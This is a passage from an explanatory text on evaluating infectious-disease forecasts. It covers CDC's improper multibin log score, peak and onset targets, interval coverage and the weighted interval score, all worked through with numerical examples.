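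In the simplest example, a team is sure that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks all three equally likely. If it reports one third for each, it scores ln(1) = 0 when the peak comes in week 4. When the peak comes in week 3 or 5, only two of its three bins count, and it scores ln(2/3) = −0.41. Its expected score is −0.27. If the team instead claims to be certain of week 4, it gets a perfect 0 in all three cases, which beats the honest report when the peak comes in week 3 or 5 and ties it when the peak comes in week 4.

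The proof explains why this happens. Replace each probability in a forecast by the average of itself and its d neighbours on each side. The result is a blurred version of the forecast, which still adds up to 1 if the outermost bins are empty. The sum in the multibin score is 2d + 1 times this average, so

multibin score = ordinary log score of the blurred forecast + ln(2d + 1)

The last term is the same for every forecast, so the contest in effect scores the blurred forecasts by the ordinary log score. That score is proper, so a team expects its best score when its blurred forecast matches its beliefs. The team should therefore submit a forecast sharper than its beliefs, because the blurring will widen it.

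Suppose a team's beliefs for weeks 2 to 6 are 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12. It maximises its expected score by reporting 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for weeks 3 to 5 and zero for weeks 2 and 6. The expected score rises from −0.447 for reporting its actual beliefs to −0.375. In this case, averaging each week of the report with its two neighbours exactly reproduces the team's beliefs. Other beliefs lead to stranger reports. In one example, a team that thinks week 4 is the most likely does best by giving it no probability and splitting everything between weeks 3 and 5. In another, a team that believes week 2 has a 60% chance does best by reporting about 91% for week 3.

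Bracher then applied the strategy to real forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016/17. The average score for the illness percentage one week ahead improved from −0.30 to −0.19, which raised the skill from 0.74 to 0.83. Scores for the other six targets improved by less. The altered forecasts were separate spikes with empty bins between them, so they would have been of little use to a health official.

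Bracher strongly doubts that any team did this on purpose. But teams often tune their models to do well on the official score, and this could push forecasts in the same direction without anybody noticing. Choosing models by past accuracy was certainly part of the challenges. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* describes a 2017/18 influenza ensemble of 21 models, weighted to maximise its accuracy over earlier seasons. If the accuracy measure gives too much credit for confidence, the weights will favour overconfident models.

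Reich and seven co-authors, two of them from CDC, replied to the letter in *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, which discussed how useful different scoring rules are in public health. An earlier paper by Reich and others had defended the multibin score as a measure of "accuracy of practical significance". An official may not care whether illness reaches 3.4% or 3.6% of visits. A skill of 0.74 is also fairly easy to interpret, since it means the team typically gave about 74% probability to a range within half a percentage point of the outcome. A typical probability for a single 0.1-point bin is much harder to use.

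Both sides have a point, but the score used to rank teams doesn't have to be the one that officials read. Bracher proposed ranking teams by a proper score and reporting more interpretable measures beside it. Officials would still have a readable number, and teams would no longer have a reason to distort their forecasts to improve it.

The multibin score could also hide overconfidence in forecasts that nobody had altered. When Bracher and colleagues compared 26 models from 2016/17, two models called FluOutlook did well on the multibin score and on absolute error but exceptionally badly on the ordinary log score. Their forecasts were centred in about the right place but were much too narrow. The top three models, however, were the same on every measure.

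*Multiscale Influenza Forecasting* (Osthus and Moran, 2019) describes Dante, the Los Alamos model that won the 2018/19 challenge, and notes that CDC's scoring rule was improper. In a test on earlier seasons, Dante had a national skill of 0.439, against 0.426 for its Los Alamos predecessor, partly because its forecasts were more confident. Since the rule could over-reward confidence, the higher skill alone would not show that Dante's forecasts were better. Mean squared error provides a check because it does not depend on stated confidence, and Dante's was also lower, at 1.92 against 2.24.

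Even under a proper score, forecasters in a ranked contest may not report what they believe, because a team that wants to finish first has different incentives from one that wants a high expected score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, by Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, studies contests in which the highest total score wins. It disproves the common assumption among forecasters that contestants will be roughly truthful if there are enough events to predict.

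### Near misses and far misses

The ordinary log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability of the bin that occurred. Suppose the outcome is 3.4% and two teams each gave that bin a probability of 0.02. The first put its remaining 0.98 on the next bin up, and the second put it on 8%. Both score ln(0.02) = −3.91, although the first team was off by a tenth of a percentage point and the second would have caused a false alarm.

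The multibin score separates these two teams because the bin the first team thought most likely falls inside the window. But it has the same problem at the edge of the window. When d is 5, probability on 3.9% gets full credit, while probability on 4.0% gets none, the same as probability on 8%.

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the bin that occurred. With three or more bins, it is the only proper score with this property, apart from changes of scale or an added constant. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this about half a century ago for smooth scoring functions, and McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the smoothness condition isn't needed. A proper score that gives credit for near misses must therefore also depend on the probabilities of other bins.

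Whether a forecast should get credit for a near miss depends on how it will be used. Bracher and colleagues cite the statistician Robert Winkler's argument that local scores suit inference, while scores that account for distance make sense for many decisions. In their hospital example from the first section, the log score is slightly better for the forecast that would have left the planner with fewer beds (−9.37 against −9.69), because its wider spread gave the actual need a little more probability. But Bracher and colleagues also accept that the log score's severity may be appropriate if a single badly misguided forecast would do serious harm.

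### The four forecasts in bins

The log score is calculated from probabilities, but the four example forecasts are single numbers. Suppose each team puts a bell curve (a normal distribution) around its number, with a standard deviation of 40 admissions, and the hub uses bins ten admissions wide, centred on 120, 130 and so on. The table gives the resulting scores, with the floor at −10.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average | Skill |
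|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −2.43 | −3.09 | −4.83 | −8.40 | −4.69 | 0.009 |
| Overshoot | −2.59 | −4.06 | −9.30 | −10 | −6.49 | 0.002 |
| Parallel | −2.49 | −2.59 | −2.76 | −3.02 | −2.71 | 0.066 |
| Zigzag | −2.49 | −2.50 | −2.76 | −2.81 | −2.64 | 0.072 |

The log score ranks the forecasts in the same order as root mean squared error. Zigzag, with its false peaks, again scores better than Parallel, and Flat scores better than the only forecast that clearly predicted a surge. The rankings match because the logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its centre. When all the curves are equally wide, the log score is squared error on another scale, apart from small effects of the bins and the floor.

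The floor applies once, to Overshoot in week 4, which would otherwise have scored −23.3. Under these assumptions, any miss of more than about 157 admissions in either direction scores −10. Admissions rose from 190 in week 3 to 240 in week 4. A team that predicted a fall to 80 would get the same score for week 4 as Overshoot, which predicted a rise to 500.

The stated uncertainty also affects the ranking, which is the log score's main advance over the scores for single numbers. If Overshoot had used a standard deviation of 100, its average would have been −4.43, better than Flat's −4.69, with exactly the same predicted curve. The improvement would come from the team admitting how wrong it might be, which is valuable to a reader but separate from whether the curve has the right shape.

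The sum of weekly log scores, like any score that takes each week separately, ignores how a team links the weeks. Suppose two teams each give a probability of 0.5 to the correct bin in each of the four weeks and 0.5 to a much lower bin. One team expects the epidemic to stay on the same course for all four weeks, so it gives the observed curve a probability of 1/2. The other treats each week as a separate coin toss, so it gives the curve a probability of 1/16. Both teams get 4 × ln(0.5) = −2.77, which equals ln(1/16), so the sum scores both as if they had treated the weeks as independent.

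Plotting scores week by week can show when forecasts were less accurate, which the average score doesn't. McGowan and colleagues found that all the weekly forecasts in 2015/16 lost accuracy when the national curve was changing course, around week 50 and again around week 10, the season's peak. A reader can compare such a plot with the epidemic curve, but it doesn't show whether a model missed the turn, predicted it too early or predicted the right turn at the wrong height.

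### After 2020

The log score did not suit the quantile forecasts that hubs adopted during the pandemic. Quantiles don't give the probability of the exact outcome, so an evaluator has to fill in the distribution between them, and has little information about its shape beyond the outermost ones. Bracher and colleagues note that with more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model will average about one outcome a week outside its 98% interval, and that these outcomes affect the average log score most. The ten-season review *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight Influenza* accordingly uses skill for the seasons up to 2019/20 and a measure based on the weighted interval score for the later forecasts of hospital admissions.

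The log score with a floor is still used where forecasts come in bins. In *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases*, Hosseini, Cohnstaedt and Scoglio (2025) took their score from a CDC challenge on West Nile virus and applied it to forecasts of cumulative dengue cases in Florida in 2022 and 2023. One bin held the previous week's total, the next held totals one to five cases higher, the next six to ten higher, and so on. They raised any score below −10 to −10 and labelled the forecast an outlier. They used the score to compare a simple model with a Bayesian version that allowed for reporting errors. The Bayesian version scored better in 23 of 38 weeks in the second outbreak and in 6 of 14 weeks in the fourth outbreak, which was the largest.

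Locality has odd effects with such bins. If five new cases occur, a team that was certain of one gets a perfect score because one and five share a bin, while a team that was certain of six gets −10. A cumulative total also can't fall, so every predicted curve rises or stays level, even when weekly cases are declining.

The log score also suits prediction markets, because traders buy contracts on fixed ranges or thresholds. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) scored 16 markets that ran on Polymarket between January and May 2026 and covered the cumulative rate of US influenza hospitalizations. They used the log score and two others, but avoided the weighted interval score because they would have had to guess quantiles from the bins. The markets had an average log score of −0.243, a skill of about 0.78. This was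 worse than the FluSight ensemble and most individual FluSight models, even though the markets' average included later prices, set when traders had more data. The mixture of market and ensemble with the best log score gave the market no weight.

In the first of these markets, traders had put 7.84% of the probability on totals lower than the one already reported, although a cumulative rate cannot fall. Moving that probability to the remaining bins, in proportion to the probability they already held, would have improved the log score by 0.08. Putting the 7.84% on totals that were possible but didn't occur would have lowered the score by the same amount.

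## Onset, peak week and peak height: scoring features of a season's curve

Four of the seven targets in CDC's influenza challenges were weekly illness percentages. For the other three, CDC scored teams directly on features of the whole season: the week it starts (onset), the week it peaks and the height of the peak.

### How CDC defined and scored the three targets

Under CDC's rules for 2015/16, *Forecast Targets*, a season starts in the first of three consecutive weeks in which the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness is at or above a baseline. Each region has its own baseline. CDC calculates it by adding two standard deviations to the mean percentage for weeks with little influenza in the previous three seasons (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017, *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*). The peak week is the week with the highest percentage, and the peak height,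 which CDC calls peak intensity, is that percentage.

The CDC wanted onset forecasts so that people could get vaccinated in time and doctors would think of influenza early, when antiviral drugs help most. It wanted forecasts of the peak so that hospitals and pharmacies could plan staff and supplies.

Small differences in how the onset rule is worded can change the onset week. Suppose the baseline is 2.2% and six successive weeks are at 2.0, 2.3, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.1%. Under CDC's rule, which counts weeks at or above the baseline, the season starts in week 2. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule as three weeks above the baseline, so the 2.2% in week 3 would break the run and the season would start in week 4. Rounding to one decimal place can also make two weeks tie for the peak, as *Evaluation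 of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* points out.

Teams gave the probability that each week would be the onset or the peak, and used the same percentage bins for peak height as for the weekly forecasts. An onset forecast also had to allow for a season with no onset. In 9 of the 77 regional and national seasons that Reich and colleagues studied, illness never stayed above the baseline for three weeks.

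Reich and colleagues measured skill with CDC's multibin log score, which counts the probability a forecast gave to dates within one week of the true date, or to heights within half a percentage point of the true height. A forecast that spread its probability evenly over a 33-week season would have a skill of 3/33, or 0.09, for the peak week.

### Accuracy before and after the peak

Forecasts in the first challenge, in 2013/14, were poor. Of the 13 that Biggerstaff and colleagues evaluated, only one predicted the peak to within a week on December 2, and two did so on December 19.

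Reich and colleagues later compared 22 models from five institutions over the seven seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17. The teams made most of the forecasts retrospectively, but trained each model only on data from before the forecast date. The comparison included a historical average, which ignores the current season and gives the same forecast every week.

| | Average skill | Historical average | Best model | Models that beat the historical average in at least 6 of 7 seasons |
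|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 8 of 22 |
| Peak week | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 15 of 22 |
| Peak height | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 12 of 22 |

The typical model was only a little better than the historical average. The best models did about as well on these targets as the best weekly model did three weeks ahead (skill 0.36) and four weeks ahead (skill 0.31).

The averages for the peak also include forecasts made after it. Scoring continued until illness fell below the baseline for the last time, and by then most models were identifying the peak correctly. One week before the peak, only 3 of the 22 models gave an average probability of 0.3 or more to the correct three-week window, but 14 did in the peak week. Peak height was harder to predict than timing. Only one model averaged more than 0.3 before the peak, and four reached 0.3 in the peak week.

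*Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections* (2026) also found that timing becomes predictable before height. In a retrospective test at hospitals in Santiago, Chile, the model often predicted the date of the peak usefully more than a month ahead, but predicted its height reliably only from about ten days before. Both studies measured lead time backwards from the observed peak, but an official looking at a forecast in December doesn't know whether the peak is one week away or five, and so can't tell how far to trust the forecast.

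In the 2015/16 challenge, by contrast, McGowan and colleagues found higher skill for peak height than for peak week. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because that season's rules gave credit for a 1.5-percentage-point range of heights, while Reich and colleagues used a one-point range. There is no natural way to equate an error of a week with an error of half a percentage point, so whether timing or height looks easier to predict depends partly on how much error the organisers allow in each.

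Revised data caused particular trouble for onset. In early 2016, the data for the region that includes New York and New Jersey showed that the season had started in week 2 of the year. Revisions around week 12 moved the onset to week 51 of 2015, and another in week 21 moved it to week 4 of 2016. Reich and colleagues scored onset forecasts for only six weeks after the true onset, so all of this region's scored forecasts came before those revisions. A team that trusted the early data and put all its probability on week 2 would have missed by two weeks and scored −10.

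### A longer list of features

Tabataba and colleagues proposed a framework that covers more of the curve. It extracts several features from the predicted and observed curves, measures the error in each and then ranks the models.

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Peak value and time | The highest weekly number of new cases, and its week |
| First take-off | The first time the average weekly rise over two weeks exceeds a threshold |
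| Intensity duration | The number of weeks with cases above a threshold |
| Speed of the epidemic | The rise from the start of the season to the peak, divided by the number of weeks it takes |
| Start of the season | The week when influenza's share of visits exceeds a threshold |
| Attack rate | The share of the population, an age group or patients' contacts who become infected |

Most of these features need a complete curve, so each model predicts the rest of the season again every week. The framework applies six error measures to each feature: MAE, RMSE, MAPE, symmetric MAPE and versions of the two percentage errors that use the median. A model's "consensus ranking" is its average rank across these measures, and its "horizon ranking" is its rank at each forecast date. When judging forecasts, Tabataba and colleagues leave out those made after a feature has occurred, because they are easy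 to get right. Such forecasts raised the average scores for the peak in the CDC challenges.

They demonstrated the framework on six configurations of one epidemic model, using the 2013/14 season in ten US regions. No configuration was best on every feature. In New England, Method 4 ranked first or tied for first on five of the eight features tested, including peak value, but ranked fifth on the timing of the take-off. Method 1 was best at predicting when the take-off would happen but worst at predicting its size.

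The best method also changed during the season. Method 5 had the best consensus ranking for peak time in New England, but Methods 4 and 6 led for the first eight weeks of forecasts and Method 1 led for the next seven. In the eight weeks after that, Method 5 only shared the lead with two others. Method 4 or 6 would have been a better choice for early warning of the peak.

The consensus ranking has a weakness when it covers a single season. The observed peak is then one fixed number, so dividing every error by it can't change the order of the methods. MAE and MAPE therefore ranked the six methods identically on peak value, and the average in effect counted absolute error twice. Ranks also don't show how large the errors are. Method 4 came first on peak value in New England even though its average error was 2.9 times the actual peak.

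Averaging the ranks again, over features and then over regions, removed most of the differences between methods. Four of the six ended with average ranks between 2.58 and 2.72, although they had different strengths. The demonstration covers one season and uses one underlying model, so it is weak evidence about which forecasting method is best, but it shows that the best method depends on the feature and the date.

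### Do these features capture shape?

Of CDC's three targets, only the peak week depends solely on shape in the strict sense from the first section. Sliding or stretching a curve vertically changes the peak height. It can also change the onset, which is measured against a fixed baseline.

We can score the four example forecasts this way if we assume that the actual wave peaks in week 4 and that every forecast declines afterward. Speed in the table is measured from the last observed value, which is 100.

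| | Peak week | Peak height | Error in height | Speed (admissions per week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 4 | 240 | | 35 |
| Flat | None | 100 | 140 | 0 |
| Overshoot | 4 | 500 | 260 | 100 |
| Parallel | 4 | 288 | 48 | 47 |
| Zigzag | 3 | 228 | 12 | 43 |

Overshoot now gets credit for the course of its curve, because it has the right peak week and Flat has no peak. Zigzag misses the peak week by one, which CDC's one-week tolerance would count as correct, and it has the best height and speed. None of these numbers reflects the false peak that Zigzag predicted in week 1.

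Scoring peak height and peak date separately helps to identify which part of a forecast was wrong. In January 2011, a Swedish system predicted that influenza in Stockholm would peak at 3.4 cases a day per 100,000 people. The actual peak was 3.5, but the predicted date was 28 days off, according to *Nowcasting (Short-Term Forecasting) of Influenza Epidemics in Local Settings, Sweden, 2008–2019*. An average of weekly errors would combine the small error in height and the large error in date into one number.

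The rest of the season's curve can matter as much as these features. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that national admissions peaked in the last week of December, declined slightly and then stayed high through February. A forecast that got the peak right but predicted a collapse in January would have scored perfectly on peak week and peak height, even though a hospital relying on it would have been short of staff for two months.

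Better weekly forecasts don't necessarily bring better forecasts of these features. Osthus and Moran found that their model Dante improved on its predecessor most when forecasting one week ahead, but did worse on regional peak height and national onset.

Seasonal targets also provide very little evidence. Each place has one peak a year, so a team that submits 33 weekly forecasts of it is predicting the same outcome 33 times. Reich and colleagues studied 77 regional and national seasons, but these provide less evidence than 77 independent seasons would, because epidemics in different regions tend to move together. The researchers warn that seven seasons are too few for strong conclusions about which models are best.

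### COVID-19 and the return of the peak

The seasonal targets depended on influenza having a regular season. By late May, a reader could identify the season's highest week. COVID-19 waves came at any time of year, and a later wave could exceed an earlier peak. The US wave of July 2020 had clearly passed its peak by September, but the next winter's wave was much larger. A hub asking for "the peak" would have had to decide which wave it meant, or how far the curve must fall before a high point counts. In 2020 there were also no past seasons from which to calculate an onset baseline or a historical average.

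The COVID-19 Forecast Hub instead defined its targets by the number of weeks ahead, which works at any stage of an epidemic. The calendar problem remains, since *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025) still described the seasonal pattern in COVID-19 data as weak. Their research group, Delphi, divides influenza seasons into rising, peak and falling phases when it reviews its forecasts. But Delphi's *season summary 2025* defines the peak phase as roughly the period when values are within 50% of the maximum, so nobody can apply the rule until the maximum is known.

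Influenza forecasting also lost its seasonal targets for a time. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers only forecasts of admissions one to four weeks ahead, and CDC's evaluation for 2023/24 scored only weekly admissions.

CDC has since restored peak week and peak height as targets, but not onset. In 2025/26, according to CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, teams could give a probability for each possible peak week and a quantile forecast of the highest weekly number of admissions. Both targets were optional and came last in CDC's order of priority. A team that simulates whole paths can get the peak-week probabilities by counting how often each week is highest. CDC won't score the peak week in a place where two weeks tie for the peak, but it has not specified a scoring rule for either target. The log score would suit the probabilities, and the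 weighted interval score would suit the quantiles.

CDC also compares peaks with its season outlook, a broad prediction published in advance. The 2025/26 outlook predicted that the peak for RSV, another respiratory virus, would be within 20% of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* judged this correct because the peak was "approximately 20% lower". The peak fell from 3.9 admissions per 100,000 people to 3.0, and those rounded rates imply a drop of about 23%. It also came seven weeks later in the winter, which a comparison of heights doesn't measure.

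Average scores for the restored influenza targets will depend heavily on which forecasts CDC includes. CDC asked teams to keep submitting after the peak, even if that meant giving a probability of 1 to a week already past. National admissions peaked in the week ending December 27, 2025. Of the 27 planned weekly submissions, 5 came before that week and 21 after.

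## Coverage and the weighted interval score, 2020

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for each week's count instead of an onset or a peak. The influenza challenges had used bins and the log score to score probability forecasts for one week in one place. The hub replaced the bins with 23 quantiles and the log score with the weighted interval score (WIS), which depends on how far those quantiles lie from the outcome.

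### Why the hubs gave up bins

COVID-19 counts varied too much for a common set of bins. Bins ten deaths wide would put most weeks in Vermont into one or two bins, while a national count in the thousands would need hundreds of them. In April 2020 nobody knew how high the counts would go, so the upper limit of the bins would have been a guess. Bracher and colleagues add that teams were working under time pressure, which left little room to design a better scheme.

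Quantiles avoid the problem because each team fills in its own values. The hub's 11 intervals have nominal levels of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, plus 95% and 98%. The US hub accepted only seven quantiles for reported cases, a compromise that Cramer and colleagues attribute to the more than 3,000 counties it covered. The European hub collected all 23 quantiles for both cases and deaths (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026, *The influence of ensemble size and composition*).

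The outermost quantiles are 0.01 and 0.99, so the format doesn't record how a team distributes the 2% of probability outside them. A team that gives 1,000 deaths a 0.5% chance can submit the same 23 numbers as a team that thinks 1,000 deaths impossible.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside prediction intervals of a given level. For M forecasts, with intervals running from lᵢ to uᵢ and outcomes yᵢ,

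coverage = (number of forecasts with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / M

A team's 95% intervals should contain about 95% of the outcomes, and its 50% intervals about half. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow and the team is overconfident, while higher coverage means the intervals are wider than they need to be.

Coverage checks calibration, the statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes. It can't rank forecasts, because very wide intervals can pass. Suppose a team finds the range that held 95% of last year's weekly counts and submits it every week. If this year resembles last year, the team's coverage will be about 95%, but its forecast will contain no information about next week in particular. A team could also hit the target deliberately by submitting an interval from zero to the whole population 19 times out of 20 and an interval that can't contain the count the other time.

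Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, report a case in which coverage favoured the worse forecast. They forecast simulated epidemics with a conventional transmission model and a simple baseline. In the faster epidemic, the transmission model's 50% intervals contained the outcome 96% of the time, compared with 41% for the baseline's. The baseline's coverage was much closer to the nominal 50%, but its WIS was more than ten times as high, and a higher WIS means a worse forecast.

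Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, repeat a principle from the statistical literature that addresses this weakness. A forecaster should make the distribution as sharp, or narrow, as possible while keeping it calibrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so it is useless if the outcomes keep falling outside the intervals.

Overall coverage can also be right when the misses come close together. If a team's 95% intervals contain the outcome in 38 of 40 weeks, its coverage is exactly 95%, whether the two misses fall in unremarkable weeks or in the first two weeks of the only surge.

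Real forecasts tend to miss when the epidemic is changing fast. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the US ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes overall, but fewer than 80% during selected waves in states such as North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan, coverage during the wave was 95% or more because the intervals were very wide, even though the forecasts were too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling.

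Evaluators can look for such clusters by calculating coverage separately for each phase of an epidemic. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) did this for COVID-19 admissions in Virginia. At four weeks ahead, the 95% intervals from ARIMA, a standard time-series model, contained 64% of outcomes on plateaus, 56% in declines and 43% in surges, so the model was overconfident in every phase. The plateau figure comes from only 28 forecasts, and evaluators can sort weeks into phases this way only afterwards.

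Coverage is informative only when it is measured over many forecasts. If a model's 95% intervals are exactly right and its forecasts are independent, 20 intervals will cover all 20 outcomes about 36% of the time, and 18 or fewer about 26% of the time. Forecasts for 50 states in one week aren't independent, since a national surge can push many outcomes above their intervals at once. For this reason, Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work.

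A finer check is to count how many outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. The counts should be about equal, and if too many outcomes fall in the top tenths, the forecasts were too low. Even perfectly equal counts don't guarantee good calibration, because forecasts that are too high in some weeks and too low in others can balance out.

### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval, it is

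IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u

The first term is the width of the interval, and the second is a penalty that applies only when the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better.

An interval from zero to a million always contains the outcome but receives a penalty of a million points for its width, so forecasters can no longer do well by giving enormous intervals. Narrow intervals are risky because the penalty grows by 40 points for each admission by which the outcome falls outside a 95% interval. For a 50% interval it grows by only 4 points per admission, since outcomes should fall outside that interval half the time.

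The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper end of her 95% interval by one admission. The width grows by 1 whatever happens, and the penalty shrinks by 2/0.05 = 40 if the outcome lies above the interval. Raising the upper end therefore improves her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of an outcome above it is greater than 1 in 40, or 2.5%, so she does best to stop at the 0.975 quantile of the distribution she believes. The same reasoning puts the lower end at her 0.025 quantile.

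A single interval gives a coarse score. In the example below, Flat's 95% interval runs from 50 to 200, and its interval score would be the same for outcomes of 51 and 199.

### Combining the intervals

WIS adds the absolute error of the median m to the scores of K intervals:

WIS = 1/(K + 1/2) × ( w₀ × |y − m| + w₁ × IS₁ + … + w_K × IS_K )

The hub's full set of 23 quantiles gives K = 11. The score is proper for any nonnegative weights, and Bracher and colleagues chose w₀ = 1/2 and wₖ = αₖ/2.

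These weights, αₖ/2, cancel the factor 2/αₖ in the penalty. Each interval then contributes αₖ/2 times its width, plus the distance by which the outcome lies outside it. Missing the 95% interval by one admission therefore adds the same penalty as missing the 50% interval by one admission. Outcomes far from the forecast still get a larger total penalty, because they lie outside more of the intervals.

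In week 4 of the example from the first section, the outcome is 240 admissions. Each team gives only two intervals, to keep the calculation short.

| | Flat | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 500 |
| 50% interval | 80 to 130 | 400 to 625 |
| 95% interval | 50 to 200 | 250 to 1,000 |
| Half the median's absolute error | 70 | 130 |
| 50% interval: width × 0.25, plus distance outside | 12.5 + 110 | 56.25 + 160 |
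| 95% interval: width × 0.025, plus distance outside | 3.75 + 40 | 18.75 + 10 |
| Sum | 236.25 | 375 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 94.5 | 150 |

Both 95% intervals miss the outcome, so the two forecasts score the same on coverage. Flat scores better on WIS because its median and 50% interval are much closer to the outcome than Overshoot's, even though Overshoot's 95% interval comes within 10 admissions of the outcome and Flat's only within 40.

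Overshoot would have won if admissions had reached 273 or more. The ranking depends on how large the wave was, even though 240 and 273 are both steep rises from 100. WIS doesn't use the last observed count, so each team's score would be the same if admissions had fallen to 240 from 600 instead of rising from 100.

### Quantile scores and the CRPS

WIS is also an average of scores for the separate quantiles. If q is the value submitted for probability τ, its quantile score is

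2 × τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q, and 2 × (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is at or below q

With the weights above, WIS equals the average of these scores over the 2K + 1 quantiles. Here are the five in the example.

| Probability | Flat's quantile | Score | Overshoot's quantile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 50 | 9.5 | 250 | 19.5 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 80 | 400 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 140 | 500 | 260 |
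| 0.75 | 130 | 165 | 625 | 192.5 |
| 0.975 | 200 | 78 | 1,000 | 38 |
| Average | | 94.5 | | 150 |

The penalties are deliberately lopsided. An outcome should exceed the 0.975 quantile only 2.5% of the time, so each admission above that quantile adds 39 times as much to its score as each admission below it. An early version of the formula divided by K + 1 and counted the median's error in full, which would give 102.1 for Flat and 168.3 for Overshoot. Bracher and colleagues revised it because it didn't exactly equal the average of the quantile scores.

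They also stress that little of this was new. They trace the ideas to papers from 1968 and 1972, and the organisers of a 2014 energy forecasting competition used a score equal to half of WIS, averaged over 99 percentiles.

With many evenly spaced quantiles, WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which needs the whole forecast distribution:

CRPS = ∫ ( F(x) − 1{x ≥ y} )² dx

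F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the outcome y was x or less and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the formula applies the squared penalty from the surge example in the first section to the question of whether admissions will be at or below x. The integral adds up these penalties over all thresholds. The CRPS is proper because the squared penalty is proper for each question.

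Suppose a team is certain of 100 admissions and 240 occur. F(x) is wrong by 1 at every threshold from 100 to 240, so the CRPS is 140, the same as the absolute error. If the team had given 100 and 240 an even chance each, F(x) would be wrong by 0.5 over the same range, and the CRPS would be 0.5² × 140 = 35.

WIS also equals the absolute error when a team submits only a median, or the same value for every quantile. In the example, each team's WIS is lower than its absolute error (94.5 against 140, and 150 against 260) because some of its probability lies closer to the outcome than the median does. When the median is exactly right, the absolute error is zero, but WIS is above zero unless the intervals have no width.

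The hub's quantile levels are evenly spaced except for extra ones at 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99, which give the tails slightly more weight than they have in the CRPS.

Adding the same number to the outcome and to every quantile leaves WIS unchanged. A forecast of new deaths one week ahead therefore gets the same score as the matching forecast of cumulative deaths. But multiplying the outcome and every quantile by ten multiplies WIS by ten, so large states and weeks with many deaths dominate an average of WIS, as they do an average of absolute errors.

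### Dispersion, overprediction and underprediction

Because WIS is a sum, evaluators can split it into three parts. Dispersion comes from the widths of the intervals. Overprediction is the penalty for outcomes below the intervals or the median, and underprediction is the penalty for outcomes above them.

| | Dispersion | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6.5 | 0 | 88 | 94.5 |
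| Overshoot | 30 | 120 | 0 | 150 |

The split shows that Flat was far too low and Overshoot far too high, and that Overshoot also had a larger penalty for wide intervals. Cramer and colleagues reverse the labels in their worked example, which has a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. They call the penalty of 40 underprediction, but it is for overprediction because the forecast was too high.

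Bracher and colleagues used the split to compare two influenza models, KCDE and SARIMA, on forecasts one week ahead in the 2016/17 season. The models' intervals were similar in width, but KCDE's were better placed. SARIMA incurred larger penalties for misses, so its average WIS was 0.35 percentage points, against 0.25 for KCDE. Coverage would have favoured SARIMA, because its 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes, while KCDE's were too cautious and contained all of them.

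Bosse and colleagues warn that a large penalty for underprediction or overprediction doesn't prove systematic bias. Epidemic counts can exceed a forecast by much more than they can fall below it, so a few big surges can make the total underprediction penalty larger than the total overprediction penalty, even when all the forecaster's probabilities are correct.

### Relative WIS

Teams skip weeks and places, which makes their average scores hard to compare. WIS is usually low when there is little disease, so a team that forecasts only in quiet months gets a low average without any particular skill.

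Relative WIS adjusts for this by comparing models in pairs. For models i and j, the evaluator takes only the forecasts that both made and calculates

θᵢⱼ = (average WIS of model i) / (average WIS of model j)

The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of θᵢⱼ over all models j, including model i itself (θᵢᵢ = 1). Dividing this mean by a reference model's mean gives the relative WIS. The reference model always gets 1, and a model with a value below 1 scored better than the reference.

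Suppose a baseline has a WIS of 10 in quiet weeks and 100 in busy weeks, with equal numbers of each. Model A forecasts only the quiet weeks and scores 12. Its average looks far better than the baseline's 55, but its WIS is 1.2 times the baseline's in the weeks they both forecast. Model B forecasts every week and scores 8 in quiet weeks and 60 in busy weeks. When all three are compared, the relative WIS is 1.10 for A and 0.67 for B.

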